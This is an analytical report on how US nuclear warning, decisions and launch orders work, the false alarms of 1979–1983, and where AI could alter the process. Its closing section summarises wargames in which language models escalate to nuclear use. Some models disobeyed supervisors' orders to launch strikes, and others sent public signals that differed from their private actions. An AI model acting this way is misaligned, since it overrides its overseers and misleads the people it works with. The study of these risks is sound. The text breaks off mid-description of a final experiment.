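# Nuclear decisions and launch orders: how they are made, authenticated and carried out, and what AI could change

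## The five functions of nuclear command and the two that run only in a crisis

In the textbook case, an order to use United States nuclear weapons starts with a warning of a possible attack from satellites and radars. Commanders assess the data on secure conference calls and, if the warning stands, bring in the president. If the president decides to order a strike, officers turn the order into a short coded message and send it to crews at missile launch centres, on submarines and in bombers, who check the message and carry it out. A president could also order a strike after days or weeks of deliberation with no attack on the way, and the process would then begin with consultation.

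*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the president's "exercise of authority and direction, through established command lines, over nuclear weapon operations". Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, facilities, equipment and networks through which the president exercises that authority. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls NC2 the "ways" and NC3 the "means".

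The United States never designed NC3 as a whole. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, trace it to a 1955 joint project with Canada to watch for Soviet bombers from a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle. Radars that could detect ballistic missiles followed in 1961, and warning satellites in the 1970s. The last significant upgrade came in the 1980s. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components today, some as simple as a telephone line. The Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, by Shanahan's count.

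### The five functions

US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions. The table quotes parts of the definitions Shanahan gives. The last column describes how often people perform each function and does not come from the doctrine.

| Function | Definition in US doctrine | When people perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | "collection, maintenance, assessment, and dissemination of information" on forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events | All the time |
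| Planning | "development and modification of plans for the employment of nuclear weapons" | All the time |
| Force management | "assignment, training, deployment, maintenance, and logistic support of nuclear forces and weapons" | All the time |
| Decision-making | "assessment, review, and consultation for employment of nuclear weapons" | When someone is considering nuclear use |
| Force direction | "implementation of decisions regarding the execution, termination, destruction, and disablement of nuclear weapons" | When there is a decision to implement |

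The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2014), an instruction that binds the service's personnel, defines force direction more practically. It breaks implementation down into preparing the order, sending it, receiving it, checking that it is genuine (authentication) and coordinating the different forces. Force direction also covers orders to end a nuclear operation.

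Monitoring, planning and force management go on every day. Sensors watch for launches around the clock. Planners add and drop targets as intelligence arrives or guidance changes. The services train crews, repair missiles and keep an E-4B, a flying command post, ready to take off within minutes. Decision-making and force direction happen only when events demand them. In Cortino and Murphy's definition, decision-making takes place "when the employment or movement of nuclear weapons is considered".

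The two groups overlap somewhat. Warning staff judge real sensor events as part of their daily work, so they regularly practice the first step of an assessment, although the presidential decision at the end of the process gets no regular practice. Cortino and Murphy expect all five functions to become hard to separate in a crisis, when leaders and operators have little time and conflicting information.

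Current plans for new equipment would affect both groups of functions. Cortino and Murphy quote a list of possible improvements from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. Better attack warning and integrated planning would serve the continuous functions. Better links between command posts would help carry orders, and "advanced decision support technology" would directly affect decision-making. That phrase could describe anything from a clearer screen to a system that drafts options for the president.

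### Reliability without operating experience

The United States has used nuclear weapons in war twice, both times in August 1945, before any of this system existed. No president has sent a wartime launch order through NC3, and everything known about the last steps comes from rehearsals.

The Department of Defense has turned its requirements for NC3 into "specific, measurable, and testable criteria", which it checks through exercises, tests and analysis. The U.S. Air Force instruction names two of the programmes for doing this. One, Polo Hat, assesses the systems that support nuclear decision-making and execution, looks for deficiencies and recommends changes to equipment and procedures. In the other, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear deterrence, continually evaluates communications. The directives governing both programmes are marked Secret.

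An exercise can show that a message arrives and that a crew handles it correctly. It is much weaker evidence of how a president would act after learning that missiles may be minutes away, or how a network would perform while losing several parts at once. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation captures the whole enterprise in a real crisis, and calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

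The hardware is easier to put numbers on. In the handbook, planners calculate the probability that a weapon arrives and detonates in its target area as

PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

where WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, which comes from test data on each type of warhead and delivery vehicle, PLS is its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch, and PTP is its chance of getting through the defences. If each were 0.9, the product would be about 0.73. The formula starts from a weapon that has its orders. It has no term for whether the right people joined the conference, whether the president understood the briefing or whether the message got out.

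To show with 95 per cent confidence that one of those steps fails less than one time in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and for p = 0.001 this falls to 0.05 when n is about 3,000. Crews could plausibly reach that number for a routine step like checking a practice message. But no president has ever had to make this decision under nuclear attack, and drills count only to the extent that they resemble the event.

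How much this matters for artificial intelligence depends on the kind of software. Rule-based automation follows instructions people wrote in advance, such as raising an alert when a heat reading crosses a threshold. Machine learning derives its rules from examples, as when image-recognition software learns to pick out vehicles in photographs. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to requests. An AI agent, usually built around a language model, pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, such as searching databases, running programs or sending messages.

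Machine learning has the most data to learn from in the continuous functions. Warning sensors regularly record real space launches and missile tests, which engineers can label afterwards and use to check a model's answers. The episodic functions have no comparable data. Developers could train a model on exercise records, but it would also learn the scenario writers' assumptions about how a nuclear crisis unfolds.

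Language models avoid part of this problem because they draw on general text, so they can summarise a warning or draft a list of options without nuclear operating data. But evaluators still can't test whether a summary would help a president in a real attack, because they have no real attack to score it against. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that even the most advanced language models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for tasks such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the criticism that they are brittle may be out of date, but the shortage of real cases remains.

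In nuclear operations, the limits on what an AI agent may do matter at least as much as its tasks. Shanahan thinks developers will find it much harder to enforce those limits than to give the agent a task.

### One person's authority, and two kinds of control

Both episodic functions depend on the president. Any use of US nuclear weapons requires, in the words of the Department of Defense, "the explicit authorization of the President". The president hears from the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior commanders, and may consult allies if the situation allows, but none of them can veto the decision.

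Under this arrangement, known as sole authority, only the president can authorise or terminate nuclear use. The Senate Armed Services Committee described it as a core tenet of strategy since the Cold War in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, its written questions from October 2025 to the nominee for command of STRATCOM. The committee's reasons were civilian control of the military and the ability to respond in time to a strategic attack. It also acknowledged periodic calls to constrain the president's power. Correll answered only "Yes" when asked whether the president should be the sole authority.

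Sole authority works only if the forces obey the president and nobody else. Specialists distinguish between positive control, the assurance that the forces will carry out an authorised order, and negative control, the assurance that no weapon will be used without one. Cortino and Murphy call the combination the "always/never" requirement: operators must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority.

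The two halves conflict. An extra route for orders, such as the aircraft that can launch land-based missiles if the ground control centres fail, makes a genuine order more likely to get through, but it also gives the military another route to guard. A coded lock or a second officer's check protects against misuse but adds a step that can fail when there are only minutes to act. A designer could easily satisfy either half alone, by letting any officer fire or by locking the weapons away where no order could reach them.

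The always/never requirement does not cover a strike that a president orders because of a false warning. If the message goes out correctly and the crews carry it out, the forces have obeyed a genuine order and nobody has fired without authority, so both halves of the requirement are met. Preventing such a strike depends on the quality of the information and advice that reach the president. Software that summarises sensor data or ranks options can affect that quality without any access to launch codes.

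### What is publicly known about AI in US nuclear command

Computers have been part of nuclear warning almost from the start. In the late 1950s SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, used one of the first computer networks to connect the centres that controlled air-defence missiles and interceptor aircraft. Today's early-warning systems still use "semi-automated technologies" to detect and track possible launches (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In the procedure the Department of Defense describes, automated displays show the event and staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, then judges whether the warning of an attack on North America is valid. None of this requires machine learning, and the published descriptions do not mention any.

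Gen. Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, gave the clearest official statement of intent in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 26 March 2025 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). According to Shanahan, he said that the command "will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability.

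"Decision-making" in that sentence does not necessarily mean the nuclear function of the same name, because STRATCOM also makes decisions in running conventional long-range strike and military operations in the electromagnetic spectrum. The only concrete AI project in Correll's answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee is "automated and AI-ready" software for the spectrum mission, which would help give forces a fuller picture of the signals around them. He does not mention AI in the section on nuclear command, control and communications.

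Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. The tone had changed by September 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risk, published *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. The essay starts from the position that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems, and the uses it lists include intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

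These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Shanahan was writing about plans for direct integration, inside the formal boundary of NC3. In the same article he called indirect integration into neighbouring systems "all but certain", and expected AI to enter NC3 itself over the following decade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is writing about the whole nuclear enterprise and whatever supports it, and it lists kinds of use without linking them to particular systems. The 2026 essay is therefore good evidence that specialists think AI is already present in and around nuclear forces, but weak evidence that any government has put a model into the chain that carries a launch order.

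Looking only within the formal boundary of NC3 may miss ways that AI could affect the decision-making function. A satellite analyst might use image-recognition software of the kind the Pentagon developed in Project Maven, its best-known military AI programme. A staff officer might use a language model to condense a long intelligence file. Neither tool would count as part of NC3, but the output of both could end up in a briefing on nuclear options. Shanahan worries that the people in the conference would not know AI had been used. They would not learn this from a promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision, such as the one that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024.

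Shanahan proposes, at a minimum, labeling any use of generative AI in an assessment that supports the development of nuclear options. The Nuclear Threat Initiative goes further and calls for independent, periodic "fail-safe" reviews of nuclear and related systems that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as designed and could be tested adequately before use. The essay warns that both assumptions may no longer hold.

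## From a warning to a presidential decision

The Department of Defense divides the handling of a possible attack into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. During surveillance, satellites and radars around the world detect and report an event. During correlation, analysts combine data from different sensors with intelligence about anything else that looks hostile. In the warning step, staff confirm the information with the sensor sites. Finally, the NORAD commander assesses how likely it is that North America is under attack. The STRATCOM commander validates missile warnings for other areas and assesses possible attacks on US and allied satellites.

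An assessment covers what is happening but not how to respond. For *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) asked officers and officials whether one command should both assess an attack and manage the response. Nobody they spoke to objected to keeping the jobs separate, since both would have to be done under extreme pressure, but the senators found little or no formal study of the question.

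The commander's confidence depends heavily on dual phenomenology, the rule that a warning should rest on two sensors that use different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars bounce radio waves off the missile. A heat source on the ground can look like a launch in infrared data, but it will not appear on radar as an object heading for North America.

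Harvey (2019) writes in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that satellites detect a launch within minutes, while early-warning radars detect the missiles in mid-course, 10 to 20 minutes after launch. Commanders would therefore have to rely on satellites alone for part of a long-range attack.

Published accounts disagree about how strict the dual phenomenology rule is. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. But in October 1979, a single radar that had picked up a falling rocket body generated a false report of a submarine-launched missile, which led to a conference of senior officers. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, suggests that signals from the current warning satellites alone might be enough to wake the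 president. Dual phenomenology looks more like a standard for assessing an attack with confidence than a condition for starting the process.

### The threat conferences

When data look threatening or ambiguous, the command posts start a conference call, and they bring in more senior people if the threat still appears real after further assessment. Hart and Goldwater give the fullest public account of this sequence, including how often each type of conference was held.

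| Conference | Who joins | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | Duty officers at the main command posts | Judge whether the sensor data indicate a threat to North America | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment conference | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Determine the nature of the threat and take early steps to protect forces | 4 |
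| Missile attack conference | All senior personnel, including the president | Decide on a response | None |

The routine conferences were so common because the satellites, which engineers had made sensitive enough not to miss a launch, also picked up many harmless events. Staff also held one when they repositioned or reconfigured a sensor. Commanders called roughly one threat assessment conference for every 37 display conferences on possible threats.

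Hays describes a similar sequence for the present day and adds a final execution conference, in which officers oversee the sending of orders. This description is based partly on records of the 1979 alarm, so the conferences' names and members may be different today.

A threat assessment conference can begin with a real missile launch as well as a malfunction. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, included four missile launches. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the president's national security adviser that the threat fan of one missile, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected the missiles, but the officers on the call still had to work out where they were going. They ended the call without going on to a missile attack conference.

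### What the president hears and can choose

The NORAD commander's assessment goes over an emergency conference line to the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. If nuclear use is under consideration, the Department of Defense expects officials to brief the president on how likely a strike is to achieve its objectives, and on its diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications. The president's advisers can argue against a strike but cannot veto it.

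Official statements describe the US president as the sole authority over nuclear use. Hays does too in one place, but elsewhere in the same paper writes that the president and the defense secretary hold legal authority jointly. Some countries divide the responsibility. Saltini and colleagues describe collective bodies in India and Pakistan, each led by the prime minister.

The president chooses from a set of strikes that planners have already prepared. STRATCOM can also adapt a plan to the crisis, for example to hit fewer targets or to signal resolve without a full-scale attack. Prepared options are faster because planners have already matched weapons to targets and worked out the timing. An adapted option may suit the situation better, but someone has to build and check it during the crisis.

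Harvey, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear programmes, compares the Cold War decision to a "multiple choice test". The president would ask how large the attack was, whether to leave Washington, what would happen to US forces if they waited, and which of four retaliatory options the advisers recommended. In a more limited nuclear conflict, he says, the decision would be an "essay test". The president might want to know whether the strike was an accident, how the conventional war was going, how many civilians a response would kill, what allies were saying, and whether a non-nuclear response would be enough. The president might also ask how the briefers know their information is accurate.

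The president can also wait. The pressure to decide before enemy warheads land comes mainly from the land-based missiles, which sit in silos at known locations. Harvey thinks this pressure has eased since the Cold War. US land-based missiles now carry one warhead each, which makes them less attractive targets, and a growing share of US warheads is on submarines that an attacker would struggle to find. In 2013 President Barack Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, but to keep the ability to do so. The United States does not disclose whether it would launch under attack or wait.

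### Thirty minutes, or several days

The table below is an estimate of how the time might be used if a president wanted to launch land-based missiles before an attack with a 30-minute flight time arrived. No government has published such a timeline, and several entries are assumptions.

| Minutes after enemy launch | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect the rising missiles | Harvey: "within minutes" |
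| 2–8 | Officers confer, compare displays with sensor data and reach an assessment | Under six minutes in November 1979 |
| 8–12 | Staff connect the president and brief the assessment and options | Assumption |
| 12–18 | The president consults and decides | A Cold War estimate of three to seven minutes |
| 18–23 | The president proves his or her identity with codes, officers send the order and crews check it | Assumption |
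| 23–30 | Crews launch, with some margin before the first warheads land | Assumption |

Zbigniew Brzezinski, national security adviser to President Jimmy Carter, believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The figure comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Radar confirmation may come too late in this timeline to inform the president's decision. Confirmation at 10 minutes would arrive during the briefing, in time to be useful, but by 20 minutes the president would already have decided based on satellites and intelligence alone.

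A submarine attack can leave much less time to decide. In October 1979 the Pentagon called William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, about a missile apparently launched from a submarine off Oregon. He later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. Harvey considers the hardest case to be a low-flying cruise missile fired at Washington from a nearby submarine, with little or no warning, and writes that "we never adequately solved this problem".

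A decision to use nuclear weapons first, or to answer a single limited strike, could take days. With no large attack in flight, the president has no fixed deadline and has time to consult allies through bodies such as NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Harvey expects the president to talk to more advisers, to allied leaders and possibly to the adversary, over secure voice and video links that need far more capacity than the Cold War system provided. Sensor data would matter less than intelligence reports, forecasts of the enemy's reaction and comparisons between options, all of which a language model could help write.

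### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The November 1979 alarm is the best-known US case of a false warning reaching senior officers. Much of what we know about it comes from Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter, which Odom passed up through Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

On 9 November a test scenario of a large Soviet attack got into the live missile-warning computers at NORAD's command centre, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. As designed, the computers automatically sent the warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. According to Brown, NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A National Security Archive summary of declassified records puts the number of ballistic missiles on the warning screens at 1,400. The NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was fake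 and started the procedures for a mass raid.

By the time the deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's National Military Command Center called a threat assessment conference, the warning was already starting to look wrong. Satellites and some radars sent data to NORAD and also directly to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command had noticed that the direct data did not match NORAD's display. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles.

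The participants judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Nobody called a missile attack conference, so the president never joined. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different timings: the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD was confident after eight minutes that there was no attack. The timings may differ because they were measured from or to different events.

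In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president or the defense secretary aboard. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody had ordered higher alert measures for any nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his memo is specific and dates from the same month, so it is probably the better evidence.

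*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. It says staff were using attack-simulation software to test the computers, and the simulation moved into the regular warning display for unknown reasons. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that testers could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force then set up a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

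Brown found the episode reassuring overall, because people had been able to override the computers. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that officials were too willing to blame single errors, and that the outcome could have been worse if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

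At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. A faulty chip had been randomly replacing zeros with twos in the messages NORAD sent out, and NORAD had no display showing what the other posts were receiving. The fault recurred on 6 June while engineers were trying to reproduce it.

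A well-known story about Brzezinski is probably about this alarm too. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack, then called again to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The time of the calls fits the June alarm, and 2,200 looks like a number the faulty chip could have produced.

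On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the Soviet Union's new warning satellites to report five US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and partly because ground radars showed nothing. The fault began at the sensors, unlike in the American cases, where the sensors had been right and the error came from the computers behind them.

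### Why a second sensor helps

A rough calculation shows how much a second sensor can add. The numbers are illustrative, and the real error rates are secret. Suppose the chance of a real attack, before any sensor reports one, is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks and reports an attack on 1 per cent of the occasions when there is none.

Out of a million such occasions, 100 would be real attacks, and the satellites would detect 99 of them. They would also produce 9,999 false alarms from the other 999,900 occasions. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, would be real. An officer who sees a warning from a "99 per cent accurate" sensor should still think it is almost certainly false.

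Now add a radar with the same error rates, whose mistakes have nothing to do with the satellites' mistakes. It would confirm about 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an attack is real rises to about 50 per cent. In terms of odds,

odds after both warnings = (1 / 9,999) × (0.99 / 0.01) × (0.99 / r)

where r is the chance that the radar also gives a false warning when the satellites already have. If the errors are independent, r is 0.01 and the radar multiplies the odds by 99.

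The errors would probably not be independent if one AI model processed both streams. A model trained on simulated raids might learn to treat some harmless pattern as an attack in both kinds of data. A model that had classified a heat source as a launch might also be more likely to match an ambiguous radar return to it. An adversary who tampered with the training data could affect both readings. The physics of the sensors would still differ, but the officers would be looking at two outputs from the same program. The table changes only r.

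| Chance that the radar reading is also false (r) | Chance of a real attack after both warnings |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 99% (almost always the same error) | 1% |

Officers faced a similar problem in 1979, when a single computer system produced a convincing picture of a raid. They caught the error because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD. After the June 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the direct data with NORAD's under most conditions before alerting the bombers. Separate models for each sensor would preserve some of this protection, although they could still make the same mistakes if developers trained them on the same simulations. Keeping the unprocessed feeds on the officers' screens would preserve more of it.

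The starting probability matters just as much. If officers think the chance of an attack is 1 per cent because of a crisis, a warning from the satellites alone raises it to 50 per cent, and independent radar confirmation raises it to 99 per cent. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that tensions were low in November 1979, so the warning met some scepticism from the beginning. The same false warning would have been harder to dismiss during the Cuban missile crisis.

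A second sensor also cannot establish the purpose of a real launch. Satellites and radars could both correctly detect a test missile, or a scientific rocket like the Norwegian one that alarmed Russia in 1995.

### What AI could improve, and where the saved time goes

Several military projects focus on the early steps. In 2024, according to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Software could also compare a heat signature with those of earlier launches, or flag a sensor whose readings suggest a fault.

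These uses are plausible because there are many real launches to train and test on. The benefit is less clear for the failures that caused the American alarms. NORAD's response to the 1980 fault needed only ordinary software. According to the GAO, NORAD added programs that checked outgoing messages against the input data, introduced a display showing what the other command posts were receiving, and changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings.

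Saltini and colleagues expect AI to enter warning and decision support first, to combine sensor data faster and then suggest courses of action. They think it highly likely that integration is already underway, but because much of the system is classified, they infer this from official statements, national-laboratory partnerships and other open sources. Their paper is therefore much more useful for identifying where AI could be used than for establishing where it is used now.

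Hays makes the main argument in favour. If AI made warning data clearer and more certain, more decision-makers would have time for longer conferences. In the estimated budget above, cutting the assessment from six minutes to two would give the president ten minutes to consult instead of six. That could be enough to bring in an absent adviser or wait for the radars.

But the president gains those four minutes only if everyone else keeps the same deadline for a decision. Commanders might instead use them to send the order sooner, since an earlier launch leaves a bigger margin before the warheads arrive. Cotton's promise to "accelerate" decision-making points at least partly in this direction, and Saltini and colleagues describe STRATCOM as seeking quicker decisions to keep a strategic edge. Hays also worries that faster sensing and assessment could leave less time for the deliberation that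 allied consultation is meant to protect. If staff came to expect an answer by minute 14, a president who took until minute 18 would seem hesitant, even though the missiles would be no closer at that point than under the old timeline.

A faster assessment may also be worse. In 1979, the officers used their few minutes to notice that the satellites showed no launches. If a system delivered a finished, confident assessment within seconds, officers would have less reason to compare the warning with data from other sensors, unless the system was designed to allow for that comparison.

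AI can save only the minutes that people spend processing information. It cannot change how long the missiles take to arrive or when they come into radar range. A president who is prepared to absorb an attack and respond with submarines gains far more time than any software could provide, but may lose the country's own land-based missiles.

### How AI output reaches the president without a label

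Analysts combine intelligence with sensor data at the correlation step, and intelligence can be used again during warning, as corroboration. Suppose image-recognition software flags mobile missile launchers leaving their bases. An analyst reviews some of the images and reports signs that the launchers are dispersing. A staff officer uses a language model to summarize that report along with 20 others. The summary that the NORAD commander reads might be a single line stating that enemy forces are on higher alert. The president might hear only that the commander has high confidence in the warning.

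In this example, each person passes on a conclusion in the normal way and leaves out the method behind it because the briefing is short, not to hide anything. A person handled the information at every stage, so the process would still count as having a human in the loop.

An intelligence report like this would change the starting probability in the earlier calculation. If it raised the officers' estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a satellite warning that should have meant a 1 per cent chance of attack would now mean 50 per cent. An error in the image software could therefore do as much damage as a faulty sensor, without setting off an alarm. Agahi sees a conventional precedent in the 2026 war with Iran, when the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people,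 as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence.

Hays notes that today's main warning satellites are formally certified for nuclear use, but the larger networks now going into orbit may contribute data without being certified. Once software has merged both kinds of data into one track, an officer may not be able to tell how much came from certified equipment.

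The labels Shanahan proposes for generative AI would help with part of this, but a note reading "AI-assisted" would leave out what the commander most needs to know, which is whether two reports are separate evidence. They should count as separate only if they come from different data and different models. A useful label would have to name the model and the original source, and stay attached whenever someone shortened the report.

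## AI advice in a nuclear decision and what experiments show

In a nuclear crisis, an AI adviser could summarise the situation, forecast how an adversary would react to a move, and draft or rank options for the president. All three are decision support, but they differ greatly in whether anyone could check the output before acting on it.

A correct summary agrees with the reports it covers, keeps any uncertainty in them and leaves out nothing that would change the decision. Staff can check it against the originals if they have time. One officer reading 20 reports at two minutes each would need 40 minutes, longer than a long-range missile takes to arrive. Ten officers could finish in four minutes, but none of them would have read everything. In a crisis that lasts for days, a full check is easy. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because someone who reads only the summary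 has no sign that anything is missing.

A correct forecast gives well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten of the events it rates at 10 per cent happen. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) gives an invented example in which the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii.

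The chance of a nuclear response in this forecast is 12 per cent. Suppose a rival model said 4 per cent. If China then held back its nuclear weapons, both forecasts would look reasonable. Telling them apart would take many similar crises. If 12 per cent were exactly right, each crisis would on average add

0.12 × ln(0.12 / 0.04) + 0.88 × ln(0.88 / 0.96) ≈ 0.055

to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 3, so it would take roughly 54 crises to get there. Nobody could check the forecast in time, whether the president had six minutes or six days.

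Officers can check some of the facts in a list of options, such as whether a weapon would reach its target in time. But the ranking depends on forecasts of the enemy's reaction and on how the president weighs civilian deaths, the safety of allies and the risk of a wider war. Two well-informed advisers could rank the same options differently without either getting a fact wrong.

### Crisis simulations with language models

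Most of the experiments test how language models choose between courses of action. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues built a game in which eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country. Over 14 simulated days, the copies sent messages and chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a neutral scenario, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

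Most of the models escalated, even in the neutral scenario, and often did so suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Countries tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes in its summary of the experiment that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

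Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national-security experts in a two-move wargame between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the game's 21 possible actions, none of which was nuclear. On the rest they differed systematically, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models also behaved differently when they wrote out a discussion between the players before choosing than when they simply stated the team's actions. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background.

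These models are now very old, but in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar escalation in 12 newer ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning model o1, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Better reasoning did not prevent this escalation, and some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same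 time.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 options between complete surrender and all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models descriptions of the options but not their numbers on the ladder. Payne also added accidents, which gave a nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident would know that the escalation was accidental.

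At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and the accident rule escalated it. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

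GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It won none of its open-ended games against the other two models, but won 75 per cent of its deadline games against them. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The sample is also small, with only eight deadline games between GPT-5.2 and the other models.

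Two later experiments asked models for advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) cast nine models as strategic adviser to a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent without nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were the same every time, and the model chose only the last move, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). A launch guaranteed victory, with no chance of retaliation.

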